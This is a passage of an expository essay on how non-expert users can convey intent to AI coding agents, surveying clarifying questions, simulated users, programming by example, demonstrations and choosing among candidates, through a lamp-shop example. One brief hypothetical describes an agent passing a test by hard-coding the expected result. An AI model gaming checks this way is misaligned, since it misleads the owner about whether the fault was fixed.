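Suppose each new wording has an independent one-in-four chance of success, so someone needs four attempts on average. Four searches might take five minutes, but four one-hour attempts by an agent would take half a working day. An agent's failed attempt can also make the next one harder. If the agent removes the lamp shop's anchor links on its first try, the second begins with a shop that has two faults.

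Searchers can also tell quickly that a search has failed. In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, an eye-tracking study, Abualsaud and Smucker found that people reworded a query instead of clicking mainly because none of the results they had looked at was relevant. The shop owner can't judge a repair at a glance and has to visit a lamp's page, go back and see whether the list still jumps.

Even then, the owner learns only that the repair failed. The owner can't tell from a jumping page what developers call the fault. The agent's report does contain technical terms, but they describe what the agent thought was wrong. If the agent writes "I fixed the layout shift by adding image dimensions", the owner may reply that there is still a layout shift, which would send the agent back to the wrong causes. The owner can therefore learn a more technical term from the report that works worse than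 "jumping".

Adding information should carry over from search to agents better than swapping words does. "It still jumps, but only when I go back from a lamp to the list" gives the agent a new fact and requires no technical vocabulary. The student programmers who got stuck mostly reworded their prompts without adding the missing facts. The junior researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues sometimes added a technical term or a specific name when they rewrote their questions. They had just read a long report on their subject and could pick up terms from it, as a searcher does from web pages. An owner looking at a lamp shop has no similar source of technical terms.

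In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues found that people do not reliably get closer to what they want by trying again. Spreading a request over several messages can also make a model perform worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared models that received a complete instruction in one message with models that received the same information piece by piece from a simulated user. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full answer too soon and then rely on it too heavily. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss.

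Those models are now old, and the simulated user could always supply the missing details. Still, the result suggests that an owner who has worked out what matters after three failed attempts may do better to start again with one complete instruction than to send a fourth correction. With an agent, starting again also means undoing its earlier changes to the files.

### When a model rewrites the instruction

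A language model can expand an instruction much more fluently than the older search systems could. It might turn "stop the page jumping" into a paragraph about reducing Cumulative Layout Shift, with a list of images to fix and a target score of 0.1. An agent could act on this more easily, but all the added detail comes from the model's guess about what the owner meant. If the guess is wrong, the rewritten instruction is worse than the original, because it no longer describes the fault the owner saw.

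Research agents, which write their own searches, drifted similarly when Wen and colleagues gave them questions that lacked detail. Pseudo-relevance feedback at least takes its extra words from documents that matched the query, but a language model can take them from its general knowledge of what people usually ask for. That knowledge is least useful when someone wants something unusual.

Rocchio's formula limits drift by including the original query in the new one, weighted by α. A system that rewrites instructions could do something similar by giving the agent the owner's original words along with the expanded version. The agent might then notice that "jumping" also fits a fault the rewrite does not mention.

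The system could also show the rewrite to the owner before the agent starts work. In the spreadsheet study by Liu and colleagues, a plain restatement after each attempt helped people see when an answer was partly right. Dogpile's users also accepted help with wording, since more than a fifth of their changes were suggestions from the search engine.

But people can correct a rewrite only if they understand it. An owner asked to approve "reduce Cumulative Layout Shift" has little basis for objecting. "Stop the text moving down when pictures load" describes much the same repair, and an owner whose page jumps only when they go back to the list could see at once that this is the wrong repair.

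## Do clarifying questions recover what the user could not say?

An agent can also ask the lamp shop owner a clarifying question before it changes anything. In the experiments on incomplete tasks, agents generally did better when they asked. But the simulated users could supply the missing details, and an owner who has no word for a fault may not be able to.

### What librarians ask

Reference librarians dealt with such people every day. Taylor identified five kinds of information that they tried to get from a person, which he called filters:

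1. The subject, including its limits.
2. The person's purpose in asking.
3. The person's background, such as their position and what they already know.
4. The way the request fits the organization of the library's files.
5. The kind of answer the person expects or would accept.

One librarian described working out what someone meant by a request for information on "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether they meant the spring terminals in jacks and plugs. The person said no and mentioned "binding posts". The librarian then suggested soldered terminals, and the person said no, they meant the wrapped type. The librarian credited practical experience in radio engineering, which made it possible to picture the parts. An agent can likewise suggest terms that the user didn't think of. But this person could reject soldered terminals because they evidently knew what those were, while the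 shop owner has no idea whether "scroll restoration" is right.

Taylor thought the person's purpose was probably the most critical filter. One request to check whether a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Asking about purpose suits people who lack the vocabulary, because the owner can say why the jumping matters without technical terms.

Even this question can fail if the person is relaying someone else's request. Taylor heard that researchers sent to the library by a vice president often did not know the reason for the request. An employee passing on a customer's complaint about the lamp shop would have the same trouble.

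Librarians also checked their understanding by doing a brief search and then asking the user, "Is this what you mean?" One thought that putting a request in writing did not help "one bit", because writing gives no feedback. These are librarians' accounts of their own work, and Taylor did not measure how often their questions succeeded.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, proposed that a good question is one whose likely answer will be useful. In their example, someone needs help with settings on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is worth asking. The make of the wifi card is easy to state but unlikely to matter. Asking whether the person has one exact version of Ubuntu with one exact version of its core software is relevant, but "no" or "I don't know" would give little help.

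Rao and Daumé built a program that scores a clarifying question by estimating how likely each possible answer is and how much that answer would improve the request. They trained it on 61,678 of the 77,097 exchanges they collected from three technical help sites. For each new post, the program found ten similar posts and ranked the questions that readers had asked about them. Ten specialists, working in pairs, judged the candidates for 500 posts. For 27.7% of the posts, the program's top choice was a question that at least one of the pair had called the best, compared with 17.5% for a random choice. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but did not evaluate possible answers. The program's advantage over that network was no longer reliable when the researchers removed the question that a reader had originally asked.

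The specialists rarely agreed on the best question, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they usually thought each other's first choice was reasonable, so an agent seldom needs to find a single right question.

The training data included only exchanges in which the person who wrote the post replied. Questions that the person could not answer were therefore missing, and the program had no direct way to learn which questions were too hard. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes later research that counted unanswered questions on help sites separately.

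Researchers have tried to measure how much a clarifying question can improve search results. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues built a collection called Qulac from broad or ambiguous search topics (*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, 2019). The topics had an average of 3.85 possible meanings or aspects each, according to *Guided Transformer* (2020). Paid workers wrote clarifying questions, and other workers answered them as if they were searching for one assigned aspect. This produced more than 10,000 pairs of questions and answers.

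One good question raised the share of searches with a relevant first result by more than 150%, equivalent to a rise from 20% to more than 50%. However, this figure comes from an "oracle" that always uses the best question available, so a real system may not achieve it. The workers also had a written description of what they wanted.

The search engine Bing has shown the public clarifying questions above its search results, each with up to five answers to click. Zamani and colleagues (2020) studied more than 74.6 million of these displays in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* and found that people were more likely to engage with more specific questions. *MIMICS* (2020) made data on more than 400,000 searches with such questions available to other researchers.

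A click on a clarifying question in Bing doesn't prove that the question helped, but users can ignore a bad one and go straight to the results. A question is harder to skip when an agent waits for a reply before it starts.

### Poor questions do harm

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a controlled study of search users, found that high-quality clarifying questions improved users' performance and satisfaction. Questions of low or middling quality did harm, and users may have been better off with no question.

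Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, studied what happens when people see several clarifying questions in a row. They gave 89 participants search tasks such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A high-quality question asked "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and listed five places with that name, including the right one. A low-quality question asked what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The low-quality question is based on the wrong meaning and asks only for details. An agent would make the same mistake with the lamp shop owner if it asked which anchor links to remove.

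On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.33 both among people who saw no questions and in sessions where one high-quality question followed another. It was 2.97 where one low-quality question followed another, and 3.04 where a high-quality question followed a low-quality one. These results suggest that a good question only partly makes up for an earlier bad one. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between people, and a session with several questions could count in more than one group.

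### Training an assistant to ask

Most of these researchers wrote their questions by hand or chose them from a list. Pranav M R and colleagues used the deleted image details mentioned earlier to train a language model to write its own questions.

The researchers started with long descriptions of photographs. One language model split each description into separate details and rated their importance, and the researchers kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details. They hid between one and 15 details from each, choosing important ones more often. Another model turned the rest into a short request. One request mentioned a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but left out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

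The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model. It read the request, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and wrote a final description from the answers. A separate model then checked whether each hidden detail appeared in that final description. The reward was

r = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details in total

An assistant that recovered six of the eight details about the caution sign would earn 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. It made 32 attempts at each request, and training compared each reward with the average for that request:

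A = r − average r over the 32 attempts

If the average was 0.5, the attempt that earned 0.75 would have an advantage A of 0.25, and training would make its questions more likely. If an attempt earned less than 0.5, training would make its questions less likely. Details the assistant could easily guess tend to turn up in all 32 attempts, so they raise the average without favouring any particular question. The two main training runs used about 150,000 practice conversations, far more than the researchers could have held with people.

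The table shows how many hidden details the assistant recovered from 78 new requests. The simulated user answered every question, and the assistant asked exactly as many questions as there were hidden details.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training made the assistant's questions far more productive but did not make it better at guessing. The untrained assistant's questions added only about 13 percentage points, so an agent may ask many questions and still learn little.

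The assistant did worse when it could decide when to stop asking questions. On average, between eight and nine details were hidden, and the assistant could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. It typically asked about two fewer questions than the number of hidden details, and a second version, trained with simulated users who could lose patience, asked nearly five fewer. Across both versions and both kinds of user, recovery fell by between 7 and 13 points. The loss was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, so stopping early probably explains it. In training, both versions had always kept asking until they reached a set limit or the user gave up, so neither had been trained to decide when it had enough information.

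Training also changed the kind of questions the assistant asked. With the same number of questions, the average question grew by 22 to 37 words and the average answer by 7 to 10. The simulated user had instructions to reveal one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the main trained version contained two or more hidden details. For most of the details it revealed, the assistant had asked only about the general topic. Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistant got its results largely by asking, since the simulated user almost never volunteered details unrelated to the question's topic. But some of the improvement came from broad questions that drew out several details at once.

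### The same assistant with people

In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistant before and after training. Each saw six photographs, one at a time, and tried to get an image generator to reproduce them. They wrote a request and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The generator produced one image at the end.

| Average per photograph | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
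| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer matches. They also read and wrote 37% more words in total, so fewer questions did not necessarily mean less effort. The trained assistant had a reliable advantage among people who answered three to five questions, but not among those who answered one or none. This agrees with the simulated result that the benefit came from asking questions.

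A program calculated the similarity scores by comparing the generated image with the photograph. The gain nearly doubled, but the numbers are hard to interpret, and the study did not survey people about whether they were more satisfied. It also didn't test whether the assistant could judge when to stop, because the participants decided that.

The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more questions such as "What should be included in the foreground". People replied in fuller sentences and hedged less. A broad question works well for someone who can look at the answer and describe it. Participants could leave things out, but the photograph stayed on the screen throughout, and they were used to describing what they saw in ordinary language. Their first requests already had a median length of 74 words.

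The lamp shop owner has no finished page to look at. The agent could ask, "What happens just before the page jumps?", which is about something the owner has seen. "What should be included in the repair?" is just as open-ended, but it would be useless because a good answer requires the knowledge the owner hired the agent for.

### When the question contains the missing word

A clarifying question in expert terms can fail for the same reason as the original instruction. The owner didn't know to call the fault "layout shift" and wouldn't understand a question that used the term. An agent could ask about the jumping in at least three ways.

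| Version | Question | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Is this a layout shift or a scroll restoration problem?" | To know both terms |
| Plain language | "What are you doing just before the page jumps?" | To have noticed when it happens |
| Multiple choice | "Which is closest: text moves down when a picture appears, something loads at the top and pushes the page down, the lettering changes, you lose your place when you go back, or none of these?" | To recognise the fault |

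The technical version is the shortest and would suit a web developer, but an owner who only half understands "layout shift" might choose it when the actual problem is scrolling.

The plain version needs no special vocabulary and doesn't limit the owner to faults the agent has thought of. But the owner may never have paid attention to the timing, and may give an honest but unhelpful answer such as "I'm just looking at the shop."

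With multiple choice, the owner only has to recognise the fault, which is easier than describing it from scratch. The owner can also open the shop and try each possibility. But the agent has to think of the right option, and without "none of these", an owner whose problem isn't listed would have to choose a wrong one. The list also takes longer to read, and several questions like this would be tiresome.

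A good agent could combine the last two by asking the user when the page jumps, then offering the list if the answer is vague. It can keep the technical terms in its own notes.

Owners can also learn about a choice from a plain question. Few shop owners could say whether a browser should keep a fallback font if the shop's font loads late, but many could answer "Should the text stay still, even if some visitors see a plainer typeface?" An owner who paid for the typeface may object immediately.

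An owner who has no preference may still choose one of the answers offered, and the agent would then record a passing reaction as a firm requirement. An option such as "I'd need to see it" would at least let the owner say they have no preference yet.

### People answer anyway

An agent may rely on users to say when they don't understand a question. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested how well people answer clarifying questions. Participants chose a familiar category of goods on Amazon, read a product's title and description, and looked at its picture. The product then disappeared, and a system tried to find it by asking whether various words were relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

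In one group of 53 people, 73.1% of the answers agreed with the product's description, 17.3% contradicted it and 9.6% were "not sure". In another group of 48, 12.2% of the answers contradicted it. People took an average of 7.1 seconds to give a wrong answer and 6.6 to give a right one, so response time was of little use for spotting mistakes. "Not sure" answers took 10.8 seconds. In the exit questionnaire, 98% called the questions easy.

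Participants answered a few questions wrong almost every time, perhaps because the questions were ambiguous. Some participants may have forgotten the description, or reasonably disagreed with the system about what was "relevant". The study therefore does not show how often people misunderstand technical terms, but it does show that they often give a definite wrong answer when they could answer "not sure", even about goods they have just read about.

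These mistakes led to more questions and made people less likely to find the system helpful. The system used the correct answers for the first group, regardless of what people said, and people's actual answers for the second. The average number of questions per product was 11.4 in the first group and 21 in the second. The share of people who gave tiredness as their reason for stopping was 14% in the first group and 34% in the second, while the share who found the system helpful was 84% in the first and 66% in the second.

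The lamp shop example shows how a bad answer can be worse than none. Suppose, as before, that images cause the jumping in 50% of shops, banners in 20%, fonts in 15% and scrolling in 15%. An agent that asks nothing and always fixes the images is right 50% of the time. Now suppose it asks the owner one yes-or-no question to find out whether scrolling is the cause. It fixes the scrolling if the owner says yes and the images if the owner says no.

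- If owners always answer correctly, the agent is right in all the scrolling cases and all the image cases, or 0.15 + 0.50 = 65% of the time.
- If 15% of answers are wrong, whatever the cause, both shares shrink by that much. The agent is right 0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 55% of the time.
- If owners do not understand the question and say yes or no at random, it is right 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 33% of the time.

"Do you lose your place when you go back to the list?" might belong to the first or second case. "Is this caused by scroll restoration?" could easily belong to the third, in which case the agent would do better not to ask. The agent could reduce the damage from an unreliable answer by treating it as evidence instead of fact. In the second case, a "yes" raises the chance that scrolling is the cause from 15% to only 50%, so the agent should still check before changing anything.

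### What simulated users already know

Zou and his co-authors were criticising experiments in which a program plays the user and answers every question correctly. Language models have made these simulated users more fluent, but many are still given an exact account of what the user wants. Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, trained one on Qulac and a related collection. It works from a detailed description of the intent behind each search. The simulated user in the image study was also given the entire description.

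*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes closer to the lamp shop owner's problem because it includes vague words. Li, Wu and Chang took 750 programming problems and made three unclear versions of each. One removed the goal, one removed necessary conditions, and one replaced precise terms with casual ones, so that "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". They tested how well eleven coding agents asked about what was missing.

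Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are harder to handle than a missing goal or missing conditions. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions, it solved 6.7% of problems with vague terms, 9.8% of those with no goal and 10.4% of those with missing conditions, compared with 89% when everything was clear. The first three percentages match 11, 16 and 17 successes out of 164, so GPT-4o may have solved only five or six fewer problems with vague terms than with the other two kinds.

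The results for questions are more mixed. In multi-turn conversations, five of the eleven agents recovered a larger share of the missing details when the problem was a vague term than in either of the other versions, and four recovered a smaller share. Vague wording clearly hurts an agent that guesses, but these figures don't show that it is especially hard to clear up by asking.

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a person who used a vague word like "organize" could have answered the agent's question. The simulated user in ClarEval is a list of topics with prepared answers. If the agent asks about the sort order, the program finds that topic and replies "Sort in descending order". A person who could only say "organize" might not use that phrase, or might not know what the agent meant by "sort order". A plainer question would be "Should the item with the highest number come first?"

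The list can even put agents that use plain or unusual wording at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues checked 200 exchanges and found that the program had missed a valid question in only five, typically because the agent used a figure of speech, such as "data hygiene" instead of the technical term "null values". When the program finds no matching topic, it replies that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. A confused shop owner might say much the same, but in ClarEval the reply can't show that the user failed to understand.

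Simulated users may also misrepresent when people give up. In the image study, an impatient user's limit came from the formula

P(limit ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

where b is a number of questions and B is the most the assistant may ask. With B = 8, the chance that the user stops after four questions or fewer is (4/8)^1.5 ≈ 35%. The chance is the same whether the questions are excellent or useless. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, and Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear benefit, even when the assistant was later tested with equally impatient ones.

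A more realistic simulated owner would know only what the real one does. It could have a record of what appeared on the screen, but not the cause of the fault or the names developers use. It would sometimes misunderstand a question or forget when the page jumped. It would still have a definite complaint. To simulate someone who hasn't decided between a blank gap and a small jump, the program would also need preferences that could change during the conversation. Researchers would then have no fixed list of hidden details to score the questions against.

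## Can examples carry what words cannot?

An owner who can't describe the jumping will usually still recognise it on a screen. People can recognise a fault just by comparing what they see with what they remember, but to name it they have to find a word and hope that the listener uses it the same way. The Bell group's students relied on this when they conveyed "motorcycle" by writing "Harley" and "Suzuki".

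An agent can get examples in at least four ways:

- The owner supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a few stock codes and what should appear beside each one.
- The owner demonstrates the task, perhaps by recording the screen while moving one lamp to a new category, and the agent does the rest.
- The owner points to something similar, such as another shop whose list stays in place.
- The agent makes several candidates and the owner chooses among them.

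Pointing to an example is quick if a suitable one exists. According to RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell*, a person may spend minutes or even hours looking for a text description that gets a robot to identify an object it has never seen, and can avoid this by showing the robot the object. But one website can resemble another in many ways. An agent given the address of a rival lamp shop's site could copy its typeface but not its scrolling, so the owner would still have to add "do what this one does when I go back".

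### Finding a rule from a few pairs

In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied Excel help forums. Many users were struggling to extract or rearrange text, and they most often explained what they wanted by giving example inputs and the outputs they expected.

One person wanted to pull numbers such as 865-000-0000 out of longer lines. An expert wrote a program that took the 12 characters after the first "]", but some lines had no bracket. The next program took the first hyphen, the three characters before it and the eight after it. It failed on a line containing "GEDA-MARY 100MG", where it would have returned "EDA-MARY 100". The third program worked by looking for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, another hyphen and four more characters. A program that accepted only digits in those places would have given the same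 results in this spreadsheet, so the person had no reason to care which one they got.

Such exchanges could take days. Gulwani built a system to do the expert's part, an approach known as programming by example. It reached a wide public as Flash Fill in Excel 2013, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe as a first mass-market product. The method has five steps:

1. For each pair, find every program in a small, purpose-built language that turns the input x into the output y. Call this set S(x, y).
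2. Keep the programs that fit all the pairs, which are those in S(x₁, y₁) ∩ S(x₂, y₂) ∩ … A new pair can remove programs from this set but can't add any.
3. If no simple program fits every pair, sort the pairs into groups and learn a condition that separates them, such as whether a date contains slashes or dots.
4. Rank the remaining programs, broadly preferring simpler ones.
5. Look for inputs that the remaining programs treat differently, and ask the user for the right output.

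The sets are enormous. To get "706" from "425-706-7709", a program could take the second number, the text between the first and last hyphens, or the second-last run of letters and digits, among many other possibilities. To keep the sets manageable, the system stores the ways to make each piece of the output separately. A 12-character output can be cut into pieces in 2,048 ways, but only 78 different stretches of text could be one of those pieces. The prototype took less than a tenth of a second per round on average, and users typically needed one to four rounds.

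Suppose the lamp shop owner wants a column of wattages and types "40" beside the first stock code below. At least two rules fit.

| Stock code | Text between the hyphens | First number in the code |
|---|---|---|
| BRASS-40-E27 | 40 | 40 |
| OAK-25-E14 | 25 | 25 |
| LED2-60-E27 | 60 | 2 |

A rule that writes "40" in every row also fits, though a sensible ranking would put it near the bottom. The owner's answer for the oak lamp would rule out that rule, but it wouldn't separate the two rules in the table, because both give the same result there. They give different results for the LED lamp, so if the system asks about that row and the owner types "60", only the rule that takes the text between the hyphens is left. The owner has then specified the rule without putting it into words or having to work out which row would be most informative.

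The owner could also describe the jumping as a pair: "If I open the twentieth lamp and go back, I should be at the twentieth lamp." An agent could turn this into an automatic test. But a careless repair could pass the test by always sending visitors to the twentieth lamp, just like writing "40" in every row. A second pair with a different lamp would reveal the mistake.

Some indirect evidence suggests that input-output pairs help coding models. In the student experiment by Lucchetti and colleagues, some prompts that lacked a necessary fact still worked because the student had copied in the expected answers. The RealSWE results suggest that the output matters more than the input, since removing the intended behaviour from a task hurt agents' performance more than removing the steps to reproduce the fault.

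Gulwani's system can list every program that fits because it is confined to a small language. An agent isn't, so it can't list them all, but it could draft two different repairs and look for a situation in which they behave differently.

### Showing compared with telling

A demonstration shows the actions as well as the result. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with language in a two-player online game. The learner collected objects that were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Some kinds earned a point and others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a written message or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, learners stated the value of each of the eight kinds.

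In the 208 pairs that finished, learners taught in words knew more than those taught by example, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. The study's regression implies that their odds of valuing a kind correctly were about 1.2 times as high when a single feature determined its value, and about 3.6 times as high with the most complex rule.

Counting the possible rules helps explain this. Each of the eight kinds of object can be good or bad, which makes 2⁸ = 256 rules. Once a learner has seen the value of two kinds, 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. A learner who assumes that only one feature matters starts with just six. Seeing the teacher collect a solid pink triangle leaves three of them (pink, solid or triangular objects are good), and seeing a hollow pink square collected leaves only pink. Two examples are then enough, but the learner will be wrong if the real rule is more complicated.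 Learners who watched demonstrations did tend to settle on overly simple rules, although the difference from the language group was only just reliable. A written message could state the whole rule, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or fill. Their written messages were much less effective, because the teachers had to refer to individual objects by position. Demonstrations were hardly affected. Most demonstrators simply played well, and 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score. With the more complex of the experiment's two rules, demonstrators thought the game was easy, while the people watching them found it hard.

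These teachers resemble an owner who can tell a good page from a bad one but can't say what makes it good. The comparison is imperfect, because the owner may see that the lettering changes and lack only the term for it. Demonstrations also did badly with the more complex rule, whether or not the teacher could see the features, so they could not replace a good explanation.

An earlier study with a similar title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), likewise found demonstrations robust but unspecific. Language had a weakness too, because many teachers who could see everything wrote immediately that pink circles were the most valuable but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a comparable pattern in artificial agents that teach each other. Demonstrations worked better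 for easy tasks, but language overtook them as the tasks got harder.

Language is good at conveying rules about coloured shapes, like those in the game. Sumers and his co-authors point out that musicians, dancers and cooks teach by demonstration even though they have large technical vocabularies. A jumping page is a movement, so a recording of it may convey more than we would expect from the game.

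People also demonstrate differently when they mean to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) compared people simply doing a task on a board of coloured tiles with people showing it to a learner. The second group visited a greater variety of tiles and retraced their steps far more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). A recording of an ordinary visit to the lamp shop might never include the back button. An agent would probably get a more useful recording by asking the owner to show a case where the page jumps and then a similar one where it doesn't.

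### Choosing among candidates

If the owner has no examples to show, the agent can make some and ask which one the owner prefers. People find it easier to choose between two results than to score each one, and their choices are more reliable than their scores, according to *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*.

After finding that people struggled to reach a target image by rewriting a description, Vafa and colleagues compared rewriting with choosing between images. They gave 500 people five attempts each to reach a target image, starting with a written prompt. Some people kept rewriting the prompt, while others saw two variations of their current image each round and either picked one or kept what they had.

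The image model in this experiment turns a list of numbers z, which represents the prompt and some random noise, into an image f(z). Adding small random numbers ε to the list produces a related image, f(z + ε). In one version, the system sampled these changes at random. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose how large the changes should be, depending on the round and whether the person had just accepted a suggestion. They trained this version with a program that always picked the image most like the target.

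The table shows how often people's last image was closer to the target than their first, with the average gain in a computed similarity score in brackets.

| Method | Varied images | Geometric tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% (0.025) | 56.2% (0.029) |
| Choosing, random variations | 62.0% (0.040) | 66.8% (0.053) |
| Choosing, trained variations | 74.2% (0.053) | 70.7% (0.072) |

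The gain was more than twice as large with trained variations as with rewriting. The pictures may not explain the whole difference, because people choosing could always keep the current image, while people rewriting ended up with whatever their last prompt produced. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model. It measured progress from each person's first image, so it doesn't show that the final images were good.

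Another of the group's tests suggests how much results can improve just from varying a prompt and keeping the best attempt. A language model rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target or the resulting image. With as many attempts as the people had, it achieved 52% of their improvement from first attempt to best.

Choices can also improve the prompt. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents a system called APPO that shows nine images per round. The user names the objects the picture must contain, and from then on only selects the images closest to the goal. A language model compares the prompts behind the selected and rejected images, then prepares the next round by keeping the selected prompts, rewriting some rejected ones to resemble them, and mixing and altering the selected ones to try something new. If someone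 selects two images, the next nine come from two kept prompts, three rewritten ones and four new mixtures. When the rewritten prompts become too similar to the kept ones, the system makes bolder changes. It also checks that the objects the user named are still there.

Sixteen people tried APPO and three other methods, both to copy a target image and to make a picture of their own. They needed fewer than four rounds on average with APPO, compared with more than six with PromptCharm, a tool for editing prompts. APPO also took less time than a method that asked clarifying questions. People reported less effort with APPO but felt less able to express themselves, perhaps because they could only select pictures.

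*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* trains an agent on choices that people made over several rounds, so that it can decide which set of prompts to offer next.

### When the right candidate never appears

APPO failed in two of its 32 trials, one of which involved a vocabulary gap. The participant wanted a picture of Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name, so they asked for "a big creature that has a long, coiled body", with sharp teeth and scary eyes. The system generated several kinds of fantasy creature, but never the right one.

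Li and colleagues explain that their method assumes the user can name the main objects. It is good at finding a style or a mood, but when an object is missing, the search space is too large for selections alone. This is a problem for the lamp shop owner, whose missing term is the most important one in the instruction. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that questions could recover the main elements and selections could settle the rest, but they haven't tested the combination. A language model might also have guessed the serpent's name from a fuller description by using its knowledge of myths, without depending on the right picture to appear.

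More candidates help only if they are different enough. If each has an independent 10% chance of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of nine is acceptable is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

Four rounds of nine candidates would raise this to about 98%. But candidates from the same model may share a mistake. If an agent assumes images cause the jumping, it can offer nine ways to repair images and still leave out the scroll position. An owner needs to be able to reject the whole set and respond in their own words.

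Candidates also take much more time and effort when each one is a finished piece of work. APPO produced nine images in about 20 seconds, and people could judge them at a glance. For nine repairs to a shop, the agent would have to make nine sets of code changes, and the owner would have to try the back button in each. The agent could instead show short recordings of the possible faults before repairing anything, or rough previews of the result. Li and colleagues think their approach could extend to writing code, but they give a web page with many parts as an example of something hard to capture in an initial prompt. Neither their study nor the one by Vafa and colleagues tested an agent that edits software or operates a computer, so the gains may not carry over to slower work.

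### Choices that change what people want

Selecting an example also doesn't show why the person chose it. In APPO's other failure, the participant found a promising image early but also selected several others with additional features, hoping the system would combine them. Those other images had unwanted features too, and the system couldn't tell which features were the reason for the selection. A short comment such as "this one for the sky" would have helped. Li and colleagues suggest letting users see and edit the prompts in such cases.

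People may also start to want what they are shown. Suppose the owner only wants the list to keep its place, but the agent offers three previews that also have larger photographs. The owner may pick the prettiest and end up with a redesigned shop. APPO assumes the user's goal stays the same throughout a task, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can shift as people see results, and they propose giving recent selections more weight. For example, if each selection counted half as much as the one after it, a selection made three rounds before the latest would have an eighth of its weight.

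This would keep the system up to date with the owner's preferences, but it wouldn't show whether the owner had worked out what they wanted or had come to prefer whatever was on the screen. Experiments with a target image can't show this either, because the researchers choose the goal. When people make a picture of their own, the only standard is their satisfaction, which the candidates may also have influenced.

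An agent could reduce the risk by making candidates that differ only in the detail it needs to know about, and by including the current page as an option. Some influence is unavoidable when an owner can't decide between a blank gap and a small jump, since seeing both is probably the best way to form a preference.

### What must not happen

Examples mostly show what should happen. A recording of the owner updating prices contains no emails to customers and no visits to the settings page, so the agent can't tell that emailing customers is forbidden while visiting the settings page is merely unnecessary. This matters because agents rarely follow rules they haven't been given. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, they followed missing constraints in fewer than 5% of runs.

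One reply is to include negative examples. *FIDEX* (Wilson, 2016) describes a system that learns to filter a spreadsheet from a few entries the user wants and a few they don't. This works well for a filter because every entry is either in or out and the user can see them all. But the owner would have to think of the emails before giving a negative example to forbid them, and by then it would be easier to write "never email customers".

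Rare exceptions are hard to show because people seldom come across them while choosing examples. If one row in 200 needs different treatment, the chance that five rows picked at random will include it is only

1 − (199/200)⁵ ≈ 0.025

A system like Gulwani's can do better by running the competing rules on the whole spreadsheet, which would find the LED lamp among thousands of stock codes. But this works only if at least one of those rules treats the exception differently from the others, and it can't find exceptions in rows added later.

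The system can also mistake an exception for an error. Gulwani designed it to tolerate a small error in the user's examples and report the likely mistake. A lamp that is a real exception would look much the same, so the system should ask the user before correcting anything.

### Putting a name to the choice

Users can also learn the missing word from candidates. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites research that sorted the terms people add to image prompts into six types, including "quality boosters" and "magic terms". Newcomers are unlikely to know many of these terms. APPO's prompt for one participant's picture of two pirate ships included "dramatic chiaroscuro" (strong contrast between light and dark). The participant never saw the phrase, because the researchers hid the prompts to keep the effort low. Li and colleagues suggest that in ordinary use people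 could learn vocabulary for later tasks by looking at the prompts.

An agent could do this for the shop owner by labeling each recording of a possible fault. It might label one "You return to the wrong part of the list (developers call this a scroll restoration problem)". The owner chooses by watching the recordings, and learns a term to use in the next instruction, in a web search or when reading the agent's report.

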